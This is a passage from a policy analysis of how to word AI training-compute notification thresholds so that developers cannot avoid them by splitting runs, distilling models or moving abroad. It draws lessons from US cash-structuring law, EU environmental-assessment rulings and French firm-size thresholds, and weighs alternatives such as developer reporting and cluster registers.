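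The Court ruled for him, five to four. The penalty applied only to someone "willfully violating" the law, and the majority held that this meant the person had to know that structuring was illegal. It pointed out that people split payments for many reasons: a shopkeeper might bring in $9,500 twice a week to reduce the risk of a tax audit, and another customer might fear that a report would attract burglars. The dissenting judges replied that someone who deliberately deprives the government of a report is hardly innocent, and warned that the ruling reopened the loophole Congress had closed.

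Prosecutors had to drop many pending cases because investigators hadn't gathered evidence that the defendants knew the law, according to the Department of Justice's *Structuring*. Congress responded within nine months by removing the word "willfully" for the offence of structuring transactions to evade reporting. Since September 1994, prosecutors have had to prove only that the customer meant to evade the report. The offence carries up to five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases, under the US Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*.

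Convictions became easier, but the majority's worry turned out to be reasonable. TIGTA's *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), an audit by the inspector general who oversees the tax service, found that the money was legal in 91% of the 278 investigations in which it could trace the source. The owners ran businesses such as jewellery shops, restaurants and petrol stations. In 54 cases they gave reasonable explanations for their deposits, but investigators seem not to have checked most of these explanations.

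The law doesn't require the money to come from crime, so these cases weren't necessarily legally wrong. But a series of deposits just below $10,000 is easy to find in bank records, and the Justice Department had encouraged quick seizures over slower cases against drug traffickers and money launderers. The tax service changed its policy in 2014 and later invited about 1,800 owners to apply for their money back. An authority that looked only for training runs just below a threshold could make the same mistake, because a developer may have stopped there for lack of money or data.

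Adding transactions together automatically has also caused problems. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a study by Congress's audit office, found that banks were unsure when to start recording who brings in cash. One large bank started at $500, in case later deposits took the total above the $10,000 reporting threshold, while three others recorded nobody below that threshold. Police told GAO that reports combining many unrelated people can be hard to use.

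The threshold is also outdated. The Treasury set it in 1972, and GAO calculates that adjusting it for inflation would have raised it to about $72,880 by 2023. Financial institutions filed roughly 167 million reports between 2014 and 2023, and law enforcement agencies opened about 5.4% of them in the main database. In July 2026, lawmakers from both parties were still asking for a higher threshold (Roland 2026, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*). A compute threshold could become outdated faster, though even with ten times as many notices, the European Commission would receive far fewer than any bank regulator does.

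### Roads, railways and power lines

EU law requires an environmental assessment before authorities approve certain projects. Some types of project always need one if they exceed a fixed size. For others, member states may set their own thresholds or decide case by case. A developer might therefore present a large project as several small ones, each below the threshold.

In *Commission v Ireland* (1999), the EU Court of Justice considered Ireland's thresholds for assessing projects such as peat extraction and forest planting. The thresholds depended on size alone, so several neighbouring projects could each escape assessment however much damage they did together. The Court held that developers must not defeat the purpose of the law by splitting projects, and that a state must take account of their cumulative effect. It reached a similar result in *Commission v Spain* (2004), which concerned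 a 13-kilometre section of a railway line about 250 kilometres long. If the authorities could consider each section alone, they could approve a whole long-distance line without assessing it.

*Umweltanwalt von Kärnten* (2009) applied the same reasoning across a border. A company planned a high-voltage power line between Italy and Austria. Lines longer than 15 kilometres needed an assessment, but only about 7.4 kilometres would run through Austria. The Court said that Austria had to require an assessment because the whole line was longer than 15 kilometres.

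None of these rulings depended on proof that someone meant to avoid the law. The Court looked at the whole project and its effects. That approach is harder to get round than a fixed two-year window, but it is less predictable, because two nearby quarries might be one project or two. It is also slow. Ireland adopted its thresholds in 1989, and the judgment came ten years later. The authorities could at least see that two sections of railway met, whereas the link between two training runs may be a file that only the developer has.

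### French firms with 49 employees

French employment law imposes several duties on companies once they have 50 employees, including a works council with wider powers, a profit-sharing scheme and a formal plan for larger redundancies. An owner can avoid these duties by keeping the company below 50 employees.

Many French firms seem to stay below 50 employees to avoid the legal duties that begin at that size. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) examines French firms between 1995 and 2007 and finds unusually many just below 50 employees, followed by a sharp drop. Without the threshold, we would expect the number of firms to fall smoothly as size increases. The paper uses an economic model to estimate how costly the duties must be to produce this pattern, and finds them equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour. The model puts the loss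 to the French economy at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could adjust freely. The concentration of firms is observed in the data, but the estimated losses depend heavily on the model's assumptions.

Some firms that report 49 employees may have more. *L'impact des seuils de 10, 20 et 50 salariés* (Ceci-Renaud and Chevalier, 2010) compared two official sources and found that the number of firms dropped sharply at the threshold in companies' tax returns but much less in payroll declarations. Different ways of counting part-time or temporary staff could explain part of the difference. Another part is probably misreporting, which would be evasion, not avoidance. A researcher who had only the tax returns would have attributed the whole drop to firms choosing not to grow.

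An owner could also divide the staff between two companies. French courts can treat legally separate companies as one "economic and social unit" if they share management, have related activities and employ what is really a single workforce. The unit then needs a works council based on its combined staff. California's AI law has no comparable rule for affiliates' compute.

A 2019 law reduced companies' incentive to stay small. For many duties, a company now counts as having crossed a size threshold only after staying above it for five calendar years in a row. This helps companies that are unsure whether their growth will last. A similar waiting period would make no sense for a training run, because the compute used to train a model can't fall back below 10^25 FLOP after passing it.

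### How far the comparison with training runs holds

Training runs are in one respect easier to add together than deals or deposits, because consecutive runs are linked by the weights passed from one to the next. This link remains however long the developer pauses, so the EU's guidelines on AI need no time window. Merger law needs either a time limit or a judgement about whether purchases are in substance one deal, because two purchases by the same company may be unrelated.

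An AI developer's motive would be harder to prove than Ratzlaf's or Canon's. Ratzlaf's purpose was obvious because the casino and the banks had told him about the reporting rule just before he split the money. Canon's scheme made little sense except as a way to get round the waiting period. A developer that pauses a run after 8 × 10^24 FLOP could blame the pause on a chip failure, a disappointing test or a shortage of data, all of which happen in ordinary work.

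The older regimes also get much of their evidence from someone other than the person who wants to avoid the report. Banks keep their own records of deposits. An acquisition involves a seller, contracts and usually lenders, and the new owner can't easily hide its control of the business. The French comparison was possible because companies gave figures to two authorities. A developer that rents computers similarly leaves records with its compute provider, but if it trains on its own cluster, there may be no outside record.

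Statistics won't help much to detect avoidance either. The French pattern is visible because there are thousands of firms around the threshold. If three AI models were trained with just under 10^25 FLOP, that could easily be a coincidence.

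## How could a duty based on training runs be worded to resist these moves?

A duty based on training runs can withstand most avoidance if it counts all the compute behind a model, starts when the developer commits computers to a run, and applies to developers with any one of several links to the country. A duty worded this way would cover the running example in nearly every form. It would still miss developers that distil a model slowly, unrelated companies that each add a little to somebody else's model, and developers with no link to the country. It would also produce more notices than the EU rule does now.

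The clause needs a basic duty to build on. With the EU threshold, this could read:

> A developer must notify the Authority before a training run that is reasonably likely to bring a model's total compute above 10^25 FLOP. A developer is anyone who trains a model or has one trained, whether or not the model is on the market.

The definition removes doubt about whether a company can be a "provider" before it has sold anything. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns that models companies never release publicly may still fall under the AI Act. With this definition, they certainly would. The EU would have to amend the Act to adopt the definition, because the Commission's guidelines can't widen a statutory one.

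### Counting everything behind the model

The total should follow the weights, including any that another company trained:

> A model's total compute is all computation, by anyone, used to produce its weights and any earlier weights that the developer started from or merged in. A developer need not notify if its own training of the model uses less than 10^24 FLOP.

Erben and colleagues favour adding the original and later training together when different companies carry them out, and requiring notice once it is reasonably certain that the total will exceed the threshold. Counting both would close the gap left by the Commission's one-third test, under which an independent company can take a model past the threshold without anyone having to notify.

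Without the exemption, a student who fine-tuned a large downloaded model on one chip would have to notify the authorities. Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* cites a rough estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that training with 10^25 FLOP cost $7–10 million when California was debating SB 1047. A tenth of that compute would have cost about a million dollars, more than hobbyists and most university groups can afford. A fixed exemption also works better for large models than the 15% line that Pistillo and Villalobos proposed. For an original model of 6 × 10^25 FLOP, 15% is 9 × 10^24, so a company could add nearly as much compute as the EU threshold without notifying.

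The cost is that a company now needs to know how much compute went into a model it didn't train. Guessing won't do. The research group Epoch AI estimates undisclosed training compute from benchmark scores, and when it tried the method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It put one Chinese model, Qwen-2.5 72B, at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, on the other side of the EU threshold. The clause therefore needs a supporting duty:

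> Anyone who supplies a model's weights must tell the recipient the model's total compute. A recipient that cannot find out the figure must treat it as above the threshold.

Developers may dislike this because anyone who has the weights can count the parameters, so the total would also reveal roughly how many tokens the developer used.

The next provision covers groups and partnerships:

> Training by a developer's affiliates, or by anyone acting for it or jointly with it, counts as the developer's own. Each of them is responsible for giving notice until one of them has done so. Renting out computers does not count as acting jointly.

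Since the total already includes everyone's compute, this matters mainly for the exemption. Without it, three sister companies could each add 8 × 10^23 FLOP to a downloaded model and all stay exempt. It also settles who notifies in a consortium with no clear coordinator. But a university with a minor part in a joint project could be held responsible if it wrongly assumed its partner had sent the notice.

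A developer may also divide its work between runs that share a plan, or between a teacher and a student model that share no weights:

> Runs that belong to one plan to produce a model count as one run. So do runs by the same developer that start within 12 months of each other, if the model from one generates training data for the other.

If a developer plans three consecutive runs from the start, the common plan rule requires notice before the first. Without that rule, counting the compute used to train the earlier weights would require notice only before the third. The 12-month rule covers distillation and, like the EU's two-year rule for linked mergers, requires no proof of motive. Under it, a teacher trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and a student whose own total is 9.8 × 10^24 would together count as 1.88 × 10^25.

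This would also catch some fairly harmless models. Suppose a company uses a flagship model trained with 10^27 FLOP to teach a model of 30 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Training the smaller model takes only 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, but the company would have to notify authorities. A model with 8 billion parameters would take 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP and be exempt. A longer period would catch more deliberate splitting, but also more ordinary smaller models like these.

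### Fixing the date

The EU duty starts when something "becomes known", which is hard to date. Committing computers leaves a record:

> The duty arises when the developer commits computers to the run, by contract or internal allocation. The developer must notify authorities at least 14 days before the run starts, but need not wait for a reply. It must keep a dated estimate of the compute for every run above 10^24 FLOP.

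Erben and colleagues chose the same event as the best time to give notice. The dated estimate is for companies that own their clusters, since they have no rental contract to show when they made the commitment.

The 14-day wait prevents a developer with a very fast cluster from finishing before its notice is due. It also delays any developer that decides late. In the running example, leaving 4,000 chips idle for two weeks would waste 56,000 chip-days, about 16% of what the run needs. In practice the developer could use the chips for experiments or to serve customers. A 30-day wait, as in American merger law, would make sense only if the authority had enough to do in that time, such as inspecting the security around the weights. The authority can't refuse permission or prolong the wait, so this remains a notification duty and not a licence.

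Extensions need a different rule, because stopping a run halfway would leave the whole cluster waiting:

> If the developer decides to extend a run so that the total will pass the threshold or exceed the last notified figure by 50%, it must notify within two working days and before the total passes that level.

Requiring a new notice only when compute exceeds the last notified figure by half spares developers from filing one for every small change. But a developer that has notified the authority of a model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP could then add 2 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning, perhaps making the model much more capable, without having to file another notice.

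### Reaching the developer

The EU rule depends on the market and the American proposal of 2024 depended mainly on nationality. A drafter can use both, and add the location of the computers:

> The duty applies if the developer or its ultimate parent is based in the territory, if the run uses computers there, or if the developer intends to offer the model, or products built on it, there. A developer that already offers a model in the territory is presumed to intend to offer the next one, unless it rules this out in writing. A developer that only later decides to enter the market must notify at least 14 days before it does so.

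The American developer that trains in Finland for American customers and the French company that sells only in Asia would now both have to notify authorities. The presumption covers established companies that say they haven't decided whether to sell in Europe.

This is probably the hardest part of the clause politically. If several countries adopted it, one run could require four or five notices, and a country with many data centres might lose foreign customers who didn't want to report to it. Authorities could reduce the paperwork by accepting a copy of a notice sent to another country, but that wouldn't reassure a developer that distrusts the government receiving the copy.

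### Two provisions for what the drafters missed

All the rules so far are mechanical, and a developer can plan around a mechanical rule. American merger law answers this with a rule about purpose, and the clause can borrow it:

> The Authority must disregard any arrangement whose main purpose is to avoid or delay notice, and apply the clause to its substance. Training a smaller model is not such an arrangement.

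A student run that starts in the 13th month, although its data and chips were ready in the ninth, would be an obvious candidate. The last sentence protects the developer that stops at 4 trillion tokens, whatever its reason.

Some capable models will stay below the threshold without any artificial arrangement, so the authority also needs a power to designate:

> The Authority may require notice of a model or planned run below the threshold if it has good reason to expect capabilities comparable to those of models above the threshold. The Authority must give reasons and hear the developer first.

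The EU already has two routes of this kind. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, technical tools and benchmarks can also show that a model has high-impact capabilities, however much compute was used to train it. Article 52 bases the duty to notify on those capabilities, so a provider whose model matches the most advanced ones must notify even if it used only 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Harned points out that this could defeat a plan to distil a large, unsold teacher model into a student model below the compute threshold. But benchmark results come after training, so this route rarely gives authorities advance notice.

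The other route is designation by the Commission. Recital 111 of the Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes this as a complement to the threshold. According to Prighter's *Annex XIII*, the criteria include the number of parameters, the size or quality of the data, the compute used (or its estimated cost, duration or energy consumption), and the kinds of input and output the model handles. A developer knows most of these before training, so an authority could apply them to a planned training run, although the EU text provides only for designating a model.

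An authority can designate a model only if it learns about the model in some other way and has the staff to make the case. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) already described the Commission as under-resourced in February 2025. Designation can catch a few models that the threshold misses each year, but it can't make up for a badly drawn threshold.

### The running example in four versions

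The table applies the clause to four ways of arranging the run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

| Version | When notice is due | What still escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Split into three runs of 4 × 10^24 FLOP | 14 days before the first run if the developer planned all three, otherwise 14 days before the third | Separate models that share the work; a student trained long after its teacher |
| Continued from a model of 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP | 14 days before the further training, from whoever carries it out | Additions below 10^24 FLOP by unrelated companies |
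| Moved abroad | 14 days before the start, if the developer is based in the territory or intends to sell there | A foreign developer using foreign computers with no plan to sell in the territory |
| Left undecided | 14 days before the start if passing the threshold was reasonably likely, otherwise soon after the decision | Advance notice of a run that the developer really did decide to extend late |

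A developer can no longer avoid notification by splitting the training into consecutive or merged runs, or by sharing it among affiliates. Like the EU guidelines, the clause doesn't count models together if the developer uses them side by side without merging them. Harned describes an experiment in which six openly available models working together beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated test of chat answers. Leaving such combinations out still seems reasonable, because this is a result on a single test and Erben and colleagues doubt that they often produce new abilities. A developer that waits more than a year between training the teacher and training the student also avoids the duty unless the authority can prove its purpose, but the student will then have learned from an ageing model.

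An independent company that adds 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP to the 9.6 × 10^24 model now has to notify. If three unrelated companies each add 8 × 10^23, the total is the same but all three are exempt. Lowering the exemption would cover them, but also a growing number of small firms doing ordinary fine-tuning. Accepting this gap is probably better, because companies that don't cooperate are unlikely to produce a single well-designed training programme.

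If the developer moves the run to a subsidiary in Malaysia, the duty still applies because of where the parent is located. The duty misses only a developer that is based abroad, trains abroad and has no plans to launch in the territory. This is a limit of jurisdiction more than of drafting, and the authority would need an agreement with another government to be notified of such a run. Such a developer could also exclude the territory from its plans in writing, then change its mind after training. The authority would then get 14 days' notice of the launch but no notice of the run.

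In the undecided version, a developer that decides on day 70 to continue from 4 trillion tokens to 5 trillion must notify by about day 72, instead of day 84 under the EU's outer limit. The authority still gets no warning before training starts. If the developer truly hadn't decided by then, a rule could only provide that warning by also requiring notice of every run somewhat below the threshold, which would amount to lowering the threshold.

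None of this helps against a developer that simply doesn't report.

### How many notices would there be?

Broad counting brings in more models, and the number above the threshold would grow even without it. Erben and colleagues estimated how many models would have passed 10^25 FLOP by three dates between August 2025 and August 2026. Their figures range from 25 to 2,007, which is too wide for an authority to plan its staffing around.

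Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, produced a narrower forecast. They assumed that the compute used for AI would grow about fourfold a year, allotted 30 to 40% of it to training released models, and divided that among large and small models in the proportions of 2017 to 2023. Starting from about 30 models above 10^25 and two above 10^26 in April 2025, they arrived at these totals for the end of 2028:

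| Threshold | Median forecast | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 165 models | 103–306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 81 models | 45–148 |

The latest detailed count is smaller but out of date. Epoch AI lists 33 publicly known models at or above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that might be, but its newest entries date from around mid-2025. The 33 already exceed the bottom of the range from Erben and colleagues, but they don't show whether the top is accurate. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the EU threshold within months. For the higher threshold, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 models by the start of 2027, with scenarios from 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030.

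These numbers are manageable for a notification duty. An increase from 30 models to 165 in 44 months is about three new models a month. The forecasts leave out some models the clause would cover, since Kumar and Manning excluded modified versions and Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V3 and R1, which DeepSeek built from V3, as one model. But even ten times as many notices would come to about one a day.

Evaluating that many models would be harder. Erben and colleagues prefer a threshold of 10^26 for this reason, and think compute thresholds work best for picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The EU uses one threshold for both the notice and the safety duties that follow. A legislator could separate them, requiring a short notice at 10^25 and applying the heavier duties at 10^26. Companies between the two thresholds would then also have much less reason to avoid notifying.

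### Can a company know whether its purpose is improper?

A purpose test makes it harder for a company to know whether it has to notify authorities. Training in stages, waiting for better data and setting up a subsidiary abroad all have ordinary explanations, and a cautious developer might drop a sensible plan because an official could mistake it for avoidance. There is a precedent for this worry in the United States, where investigators looking into cash deposits pursued many people whose money was legal.

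To limit the damage, the clause should require a developer to send the notice if the authority finds that an arrangement was mainly meant to avoid it, and should impose a fine only if the developer knew or should have known that notice was due. The authority could also answer questions about planned arrangements within, say, ten working days. Some uncertainty would remain, but a developer in doubt can remove it by notifying, which takes very little effort.

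The alternative is to rely on mechanical rules alone and amend them whenever someone finds a way around them. This is fairer to companies and may be enough while there are only a few dozen companies. But compute rules become outdated quickly, and amending a statute can take longer than training several generations of models.

### Are compute thresholds failing altogether?

Some critics think better wording would only prolong a bad idea. In Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, the policy writer Dean Ball argues that two trends undermine compute thresholds. As compute gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more and more of the industry, including small firms. If legislators raise it, they miss capable models, because developers also learn to do more with less compute. Ball's example is GPT-4, which OpenAI launched in March 2023 and which he describes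 as having 1.8 trillion parameters. Eighteen months later, models with 8 billion parameters matched the original GPT-4 on key benchmarks.

Ball adds two newer problems. One is that developers are using more compute at inference. Ball thought SB 1047, a bill meant for the next generation of models, would probably not have covered OpenAI's first reasoning models. Developers may also learn to spread training over many data centres. If each data centre had to identify customers who used more than a certain amount of compute, developers would know how small to keep each part of a training run.

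Splitting a training run across data centres can avoid a rule that counts compute at each site. It works much less well against a duty that counts all the compute used to develop a model, because 10^26 operations spread across ten sites are still 10^26 operations, and the developer knows the total. The run would be harder for an authority to find, but the developer would still have to notify it.

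The argument from efficiency is harder to answer. A notification threshold can't keep track of every model that reaches the level of GPT-4, and an authority that wants to track them all needs another tool. But a threshold can still identify the largest new runs, which are the most likely to produce abilities that nobody has seen before. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, defend thresholds in roughly these terms, as a first filter that prompts closer scrutiny and needs a way to be updated. Ball objects mainly to using compute thresholds for rules that impose real costs on developers, but accepts them as a temporary way to get the leading companies to talk to the government about their plans, which is close to what a short notice would do.

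Erben and colleagues support thresholds but warn that every definition of cumulative compute encourages designs that "comply technically while circumventing the spirit of compute accounting". This clause, for instance, would give developers a reason to prefer groups of separate models over merged ones. Counting compute by default, with few exceptions, leaves fewer such openings than listing the techniques to be counted, and the purpose rule and designation cover some of the rest. New training methods will still create openings that drafters cannot foresee today.

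They also say that no wording would work if companies stopped training new large models and kept improving old ones with post-training that uses little compute. Abilities could then rise while total compute barely grew. In 2025 they saw no sign of this, since the compute behind leading models was still growing four- to fivefold a year. If it happened, a much lower threshold would flood the authority with notices without reliably identifying the most capable models.

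### Who should change the threshold, and how often?

In the EU, Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It would do this through a delegated act, which it can adopt without a new law unless Parliament or the member states object. The threshold was still 10^25 in the consolidated text of July 2026. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, according to Bertuzzi, but by April the Commission hadn't committed to one.

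The phrase "when necessary" sets no date for reviewing the threshold. Erben and colleagues recommend a review twice a year that considers how many models the threshold covers, how much recent models have improved and how much efficiency has increased. At the current pace, training compute roughly doubles between reviews. They also lean towards giving the job to a permanent expert body that follows the field continuously, because developers could time their runs and announcements around a predictable review.

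For advance notice, predictability matters more than they allow, since a developer has to know the threshold when it commits its computers. The two ideas fit together if permanent staff do the work and changes take effect only on fixed dates:

> The Authority must review the threshold every six months and publish any change at least three months before it takes effect. A run is subject to the threshold in force when the developer commits computers to it.

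A developer could hurry to commit to a run before a lower threshold took effect, but this would exempt only that one run from it. Erben and colleagues also propose that authorities publish a forecast of future thresholds so that companies can plan further ahead.

A formula could set the threshold automatically, for example at a tenth of the largest known training run, so that the authority would not have to decide. Kumar and Manning expect such a threshold to cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year in their median forecast, with a range of 6 to 35. The largest run in Epoch AI's list is xAI's Grok-3, at an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, which would put the threshold at 4.6 × 10^25. But the threshold would depend on what the leading company chooses to disclose. If it announced a run ten times larger, the threshold would rise tenfold, and many models would immediately fall below it without having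 become any safer.

SB 1047 used a different formula, which required a training run to exceed both 10^26 operations and $100 million in cost. Hyperdimensional notes that this would have raised the compute threshold gradually as prices fell. But cost is easier to manipulate than compute, especially for a company that sets the internal price of its own cluster. Both formulas would be useful evidence at a six-monthly review, but they would not bind the authority.

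## Would it be better to report on developers and data centres than on runs?

A government could instead require regular reports from large AI companies, keep a register of large clusters, or ask companies to account for all the computing they do. None of these measures depends on where one training run ends and the next begins, so a developer gains little by splitting a run or claiming it hasn't planned one. But they wouldn't reliably give an authority notice of a particular run before it starts, so they would work better as a supplement to notice of runs than as a replacement.

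### Regular reports from large developers

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the law should cover large AI companies rather than particular models. They compare frontier AI with banking, where products change quickly and American law often bases a firm's duties on its size. Drug development, by contrast, changes slowly enough for regulators to deal with one product at a time.

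Their sample text covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the last calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Such a company might have to disclose at regular intervals whether it had found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any model it was training, storing or using. Between reports, it might have to disclose any major decision likely to make its systems much more capable or to add a substantial risk of severe harm, whether it called this a new model, a change to an old one or a new form of training.

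Ball and Ramakrishnan illustrate the advantage with a hypothetical case of AI doing research. Suppose a company uses a model above the compute threshold to discover a better network design, then trains a second model with that design using far less compute. A rule based on compute would have to specify whether the second model counts as above the threshold because of where its design came from, and whether it still counts if human researchers contributed half the idea. If the company has to report on all its work, it must report the second model in either case.

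This design largely removes the advantage of splitting a run, because three runs of 4 × 10^24 FLOP cost about as much as one of 1.2 × 10^25. A covered company also has to report on models it distils or builds from older ones, and it can't put off a regular report by saying that nothing is planned. The words "plans to spend" could cause disputes in a company's first year above the spending threshold, but its actual spending settles the matter the year after. Money spent on a foreign data centre still counts, but the sample text doesn't specify which foreign companies the law covers, so a drafter would have to choose between nationality and market as the basis for coverage.

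The $1 billion threshold is far too high to cover the running example. At Jack Clark's rough price for 10^25 FLOP, the run would cost $8–12 million, and a company could do 80 of them a year without being covered. The threshold would also leave out a small company that made somebody else's large model more dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach may be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and admit that they have no very good answer for those models. A lower threshold would help, but it would also cover many companies that never train a large model.

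A spending threshold also needs updating. LawAI's *Scoping and Definitions Comments* (2025), which predate the Carnegie paper, defend numerical thresholds as a way to keep rules narrow and proportionate, but accept that legislators will have to revise them. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect to revise a spending threshold less often than a compute threshold, because frontier companies change more slowly than their models. That seems right, though their spending can change quickly too.

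### Which companies count as one?

If the threshold applies to each company's spending, a group that spends $1.8 billion could stay under it by dividing the work among three subsidiaries at $600 million each. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law already has ways to deal with this. Courts in some cases disregard the separation between a company and its owner, labour law can treat several firms as one integrated enterprise, and banking law looks at who controls whom. They also expect such schemes to be obvious, since so few companies can credibly claim to be at the frontier. It would be simpler still for the statute to count affiliates' spending together, as California does with revenue.

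Joint projects are harder to cover. If two unrelated companies each put $600 million into a new company that trains models, the new company spends $1.2 billion and is covered. But if they share the same work under a contract instead, each spends only $600 million and neither is covered. To close this gap, the text would have to count a joint project's full spending towards every partner's total, which could also bring in a partner that only supplied data.

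Somebody also has to decide which spending counts. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes seven principles for this, partly to reduce gaming and to avoid discouraging companies from reducing risks. If safety testing counted towards the $1 billion, a company at $980 million would have a reason to do less of it, but excluding it would give the company a reason to describe ordinary research as safety testing.

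Regular reports come too late to stop a particular run unless they cover future plans. The duty to disclose major decisions could give earlier warning, but Ball and Ramakrishnan set no deadline for it. Requiring a company to disclose its decision to start a large run is also still a duty to notify of runs, except that the threshold is a "substantial capability gain" instead of a number of FLOP. That wording covers more, but the company has to predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

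Legislators are still working out which companies such duties should cover. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) describes a Senate measure under which the Federal Trade Commission would enforce disclosure by certain AI companies. In California, which companies to cover is still one of the open questions in carrying out SB 53, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026).

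### Reporting how much of the research AI does

In October 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, 2026). ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) had set out a detailed scheme of this kind in August.

The August plan borrows from the reports that American companies send to the stock market regulator. Each covered developer would file a confidential report every quarter, and another within four business days of discovering a material change in how far AI automates its research. The reports would include auditable figures, such as the share of compute that goes to AI systems working on their own and the share of those systems' output that a human examines. Companies could add their own estimates, such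 as how many hours of a researcher's work the AI had done, but could not substitute them for the auditable figures.

Reporting on developers would cover changes in research that a duty based on runs can easily miss. If AI systems find a way to train equally capable models with a tenth of the compute, a developer's next run may fall below the threshold, but the developer's quarterly report should show that its research has changed.

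The plan still depends partly on runs, because it covers a developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Somebody therefore still has to decide how to count a model's compute. But once a developer has reached the compute threshold, it can't leave the plan by making its next runs smaller, as long as it keeps spending at least $100 million a year on training.

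Automated research is also hard to define. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks whether using a coding agent to improve a training pipeline would count as self-improvement, and whether the answer changes if the agent also runs experiments and picks the best results. Lorica raises this about proposals for a pause, where a vague definition could leave companies unsure what they may do. Vagueness matters less in a reporting rule, because a company can describe a doubtful case. Measurement is the bigger problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised OpenAI's plan for a federal law because it relied on metrics for recursive self-improvement that don't exist yet. ARI's compute shares are cruder than such metrics, but a company can produce them now.

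ARI would also let senior officials halt development in an emergency. An order would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Officials could therefore stop a run, but they wouldn't necessarily learn from the filings that one was about to start, because an ordinary large run needn't involve any change in how the company does research. The plan does require each developer's safety framework to state when it will notify the federal authorities about each kind of risk, and a regulator could use its minimum standards to require that frameworks include notice before a large run.

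The filings would take some staff time and require a good deal of trust from developers, since they describe a company's most valuable methods. Officials would also have to be able to understand them. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, the Institute for Progress, a think tank, calls on Congress to give the government's AI testing centre at least $84 million a year.

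### Registers of large clusters

Developers also need hardware. The 2023 executive order covered anyone who would "acquire, develop, or possess a potential large-scale computing cluster", as quoted by the law firm Covington. Its threshold of 10^20 operations per second is equivalent to about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, would set a much lower threshold. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), is meant to postpone superintelligence, for decades if necessary. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the treaty would cover clusters equivalent to 16 or more H100s, require monitoring of training above 10^22 FLOP and prohibit it above 10^24.

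The two thresholds differ by a factor of more than 6,000 because they serve different purposes. At 40% of their theoretical speed, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP and 59 years to complete the run in our example, so nobody could do much prohibited training on a cluster too small for the treaty to cover. The American threshold was meant to identify a handful of giant sites, and the 4,000 chips in the example would have fallen far below it.

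A register built around the EU threshold would need a line somewhere between them. To perform 10^25 FLOP within a year at 40% of its theoretical speed, a cluster needs

10^25 ÷ (0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 seconds) ≈ 8 × 10^17 operations per second,

which is about 800 H100s. This is close to the line in November's American export rule on remote access. A developer could stay below it only by training for more than a year or by using several clusters.

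A register covers the chips whether the owner uses them for one run or three, starts from an existing model, or has no plans at all. Location still matters, since a national register covers only clusters within the country unless it also applies to domestic companies' sites abroad. MIRI would address this through an international agreement, which is a lot to ask if the aim is only to get notice of training runs. If a developer rents the chips, the register lists the owner rather than the developer.

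A rule that covers data centres has to define what counts as one cluster. Three buildings with 40,000 H100s each are below the American threshold separately but above it together. Adding up linked data centres, as the export rule does, would help, but the drafter has to specify how fast the link must be. The text also has to specify the number format, because an H100 performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. A cluster of 60,000 H100s is above the threshold if 8-bit operations are counted and below it if 16-bit operations are.

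Registering takes little effort, because owners know what they have bought. The total burden depends mostly on how many owners must register. Sixteen H100s cost about half a million dollars in 2025, which many universities and small firms can afford. A threshold of 800 chips would exempt most of them, but it would still cover data centres used only to run trained models for customers.

A register can give early warning that somebody will be able to carry out a large run. If the duty applies while the cluster is being built, as the word "develop" in the order suggests, the authority may learn of the cluster many months before its first run. But the cluster may then operate for years, and the authority won't know from the register when a large run will take place. To learn of a run in time to halt it, the authority would have to keep asking the owner or have inspectors on site.

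### Accounts of all the computing a company does

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose something closer to a company's financial accounts. They want to make it possible to check a slowdown, in which companies move compute from research to serving customers. Their method has four steps:

1. The company logs all the computing it uses, in GPU-hours (one chip working for one hour). Each entry records such things as who started the work, when, and on which type of chip. For research, it also records the code and data, and which other jobs the work set off.
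2. The company converts the different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and sorts the work by purpose, using both AI and human reviewers. It also estimates how much hardware stood idle.
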